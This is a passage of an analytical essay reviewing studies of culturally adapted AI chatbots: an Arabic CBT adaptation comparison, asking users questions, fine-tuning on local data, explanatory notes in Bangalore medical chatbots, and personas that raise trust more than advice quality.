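Fixed material is easier to check before anyone uses it. *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson, 2026) compared an AI's and a psychologist's versions of two Swedish CBT exercises, which each had translated into Arabic and adapted. One exercise taught people to face what they fear, and the other to notice automatic thoughts. The psychologist, who had a Syrian background, spent four and a half hours on the task. He and the AI received the same instructions, except that the AI also had to play the role of a psychologist. The instructions were based on a framework that covers language, metaphors, goals and other parts of a treatment.

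The raters were 128 Arabic speakers with immigrant or refugee backgrounds, nearly all living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. Each read two texts without knowing who had produced them. They rated how well each text reflected their culture, with total scores from 5 to 25, and how acceptable they found it.

In the first round, the AI's texts scored higher for cultural relevance. The lead was 2.1 points based on the published averages, but one of those averages doesn't match its component scores, and the real lead is probably about 1.5. In the second round, when everyone read another text, there was no clear difference in cultural relevance. Acceptability did not differ clearly in either round.

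The result is encouraging for clinics that can't afford a specialist, but the study compared the AI with only one psychologist, and another might have done better. The raters were also not patients, and their ratings don't show whether the exercises relieve anxiety. In the Canadian trial, clients preferred the adapted therapy but did not improve more with it. The method may also work less well in a language such as Tigrinya, which has much less text than Arabic for a model to learn from.

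### Asking the user first

A chatbot could avoid many guesses by asking the user. The young adults in the workshop run by Jeon and colleagues summed this up as "Don't Assume, Just Ask". One team proposed a chatbot that helps someone come out to their family. It would give the user a questionnaire, repeat the questions from time to time, and remember which subjects upset the user so that it could handle them carefully.

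Users had complained that chatbots don't ask, so this design may well please them. A limited search found no experiment that tests whether questions about culture lead to better advice. The health test gives some reason to doubt that they do. GPT-5.2 had a complete list of each patient's norms, which is more than any questionnaire is likely to collect, and it still gave too little weight to most of the norms the patients followed. Asking could therefore take up users' time and raise their trust without improving the advice.

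Asking users questions also puts their privacy at risk. The workshop participants mostly thought of privacy as protection from gossip. One said a friend might tell other people, while what she told a chatbot "just stays there". But a leaked record of someone's ethnicity, immigration history and sexuality could do them serious harm, especially in a country that punishes homosexuality.

Background questions may also create new stereotypes. If a user ticks "Nigerian" and "Christian", the chatbot may guess everything else from those two labels. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a chatbot often needs to know a user's circumstances more than their identity. Someone could write, "I can't discuss this with my parents," which rules out more bad advice than their nationality or religion would, while revealing less about them.

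A chatbot can easily reduce the burden on users by asking only questions whose answers could change its advice. If a man is thinking of moving out of his parents' house, one question about who depends on his income may help more than ten about his background. Researchers could test this by giving people versions of the same chatbot that ask no questions, one such question or a full questionnaire, then asking readers from similar families to judge the advice without knowing which version produced it.

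### Training on local data

Besides using prompts and questions, developers can change the model itself by fine-tuning it on local examples. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on the preferences of annotators from different cultures. After fine-tuning, the share of test questions to which one model, Mistral 7B, gave harmful answers fell from 71.96% to 3.07%.

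The drop is impressive, but the questions were hostile, such as how immigrants lower the value of Arab labour markets. A model can do well on such a test by refusing to answer, which wouldn't help an Arab woman who wants to know how to tell her father about a job abroad. The test shows that feedback from people in different cultures can stop a small model from insulting them, but not whether it makes the model a better adviser.

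*CultureConverse* (2026) comes closer to advice. Its researchers simulated conversations in which people from East and Southeast Asia ask an assistant for help, and used them for both testing and training. Models trained on these conversations also improved on other tests of culture, including some with several turns, which suggests that the models learned something more general than the answers to one test. But the researchers warn that the simulated conversations are not a perfect guide to how real people write.

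In the study of false customs in prompts, training models on correct answers about each country made them more likely to accept any claim in the prompt. Developers therefore need to test retrained models with mistaken and unusual users as well as typical ones.

Another approach is to build the chatbot with the people who will use it. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of mental health chatbots, only a quarter of which had explicitly adapted the chatbot to a culture. It describes a chatbot for older people in Thailand that drew on Buddhist principles and traditional sayings, and work in Peru that involved Quechua-speaking teenagers in the design. Only one of the studies reviewed took place in Africa.

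Lebese and Tsibolane overstate their evidence when they call cultural adaptation a prerequisite for effectiveness. Many of the chatbots they reviewed had not been adapted, yet studies reported less anxiety and depression among users. As with adapted therapy, only a comparison with the unadapted version could show that adaptation helps. They are more convincing on practical obstacles. A chatbot that needs a fast connection and a recent phone will be useless to many people in rural Africa, however well it fits their culture.

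### Making the conflict visible

A developer that can't make advice fit its users may still be able to help them see where it doesn't fit. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, tested a version of this approach in Bangalore. Many Indian doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds and give injections for headaches, against medical guidelines, so patients have come to expect these treatments, and a chatbot that follows the guidelines can look incompetent to them.

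In one study, 100 adults saw pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a headache. In each pair, both chatbots made the same diagnosis, but one recommended the guideline treatment and the other the customary one. Most participants preferred the chatbot that recommended the customary treatment.

Another 100 adults saw the same customary advice next to guideline advice that included a short note. The note for the common cold explained that the recommended treatment was better than antibiotics, which work against bacterial infections but not colds. With the notes, preferences shifted towards the guideline advice among both more and less educated participants.

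The note acknowledged what people expected and explained why the advice was different. A chatbot could add a similar note to family advice. If it suggests that a man tell his parents about his engagement by phone, it could add that some families would expect him to visit, and that his parents may be hurt if he doesn't. He could then judge whether his family is one of them. Such a note would make a hidden assumption explicit, and Barkin's argument about fluent chatbots is a reason to do that.

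The Bangalore study can't show whether this would work. Its participants chose between written conversations about imaginary patients, and the researchers did not randomly assign who saw the notes. The notes also gave a medical reason, which may have mattered more than the mention of local practice. They led people to accept the chatbot's advice, but a good note about a family dispute should sometimes lead people to reject it. A chatbot also can't warn users about a conflict it fails to detect, and it is most likely to miss conflicts in the communities it has the least information about.

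General warnings are easier to add, but Jeon and colleagues report that there is little evidence they work. Their participants wanted a chatbot to state its limits at the start of a conversation, but several said that if it resisted a request, they would reword the request or start again until it complied. People who work around a refusal may pay little attention to a general warning. The writing experiment that showed people a chart of the AI's values also did not establish whether they rejected the right suggestions.

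Teaching people about the risks may help more. On the second day of their workshop, Jeon and colleagues discussed with participants a list of harmful chatbot behaviours based partly on guidance from the American Psychological Association. One participant named privacy breaches as a concern before the workshop, and several more did afterwards. With only 13 participants and no comparison group, this is a hint at most, and it concerns privacy rather than cultural fit. The researchers did not check whether participants changed what they typed into chatbots the following week.

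### When the tone improves more than the advice

Some remedies could make users believe that a chatbot understands them without making its advice much better. Won and Hu's personas used friendlier language but gave less concrete help. One workshop participant wanted chatbots that could act as an "Asian American, Christian, or a queer therapist", because people often look for a therapist with a particular perspective. A developer could quickly create all three by writing three prompts. None of the chatbots would have experience of growing up in an immigrant family or a church, but a user might assume from the label that they did.

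The invented figures from the argument for harm, in which six people in 1,000 came to harm, show why this matters. Suppose a new persona lowers the share of answers that don't fit from 60% to 55%, but raises the share of users who believe the chatbot understands their culture from 50% to 75%. If the other figures stay the same, then:

1,000 × 0.55 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 8.25

Harm rises by more than a third even though the advice has improved. The persona multiplies belief by 1.5, so the share of bad answers would have to fall below 40% for harm to drop below its original level. The example assumes that only users who believe the advice come to harm. Some sceptical users probably follow bad advice too, which would make extra belief matter less and better advice matter more.

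Too little trust also does harm, so developers need to know how much a change improves the advice as well as how much it increases trust.

Before releasing a change, a developer could test whether it improves the chatbot's advice or only makes users feel better understood. Readers from the relevant community would judge the old and new answers without knowing which was which, while a separate group of users rated how well the chatbot understood them. If the users' ratings rose sharply but the readers saw little improvement, the developer should hold the change back until the advice improved.
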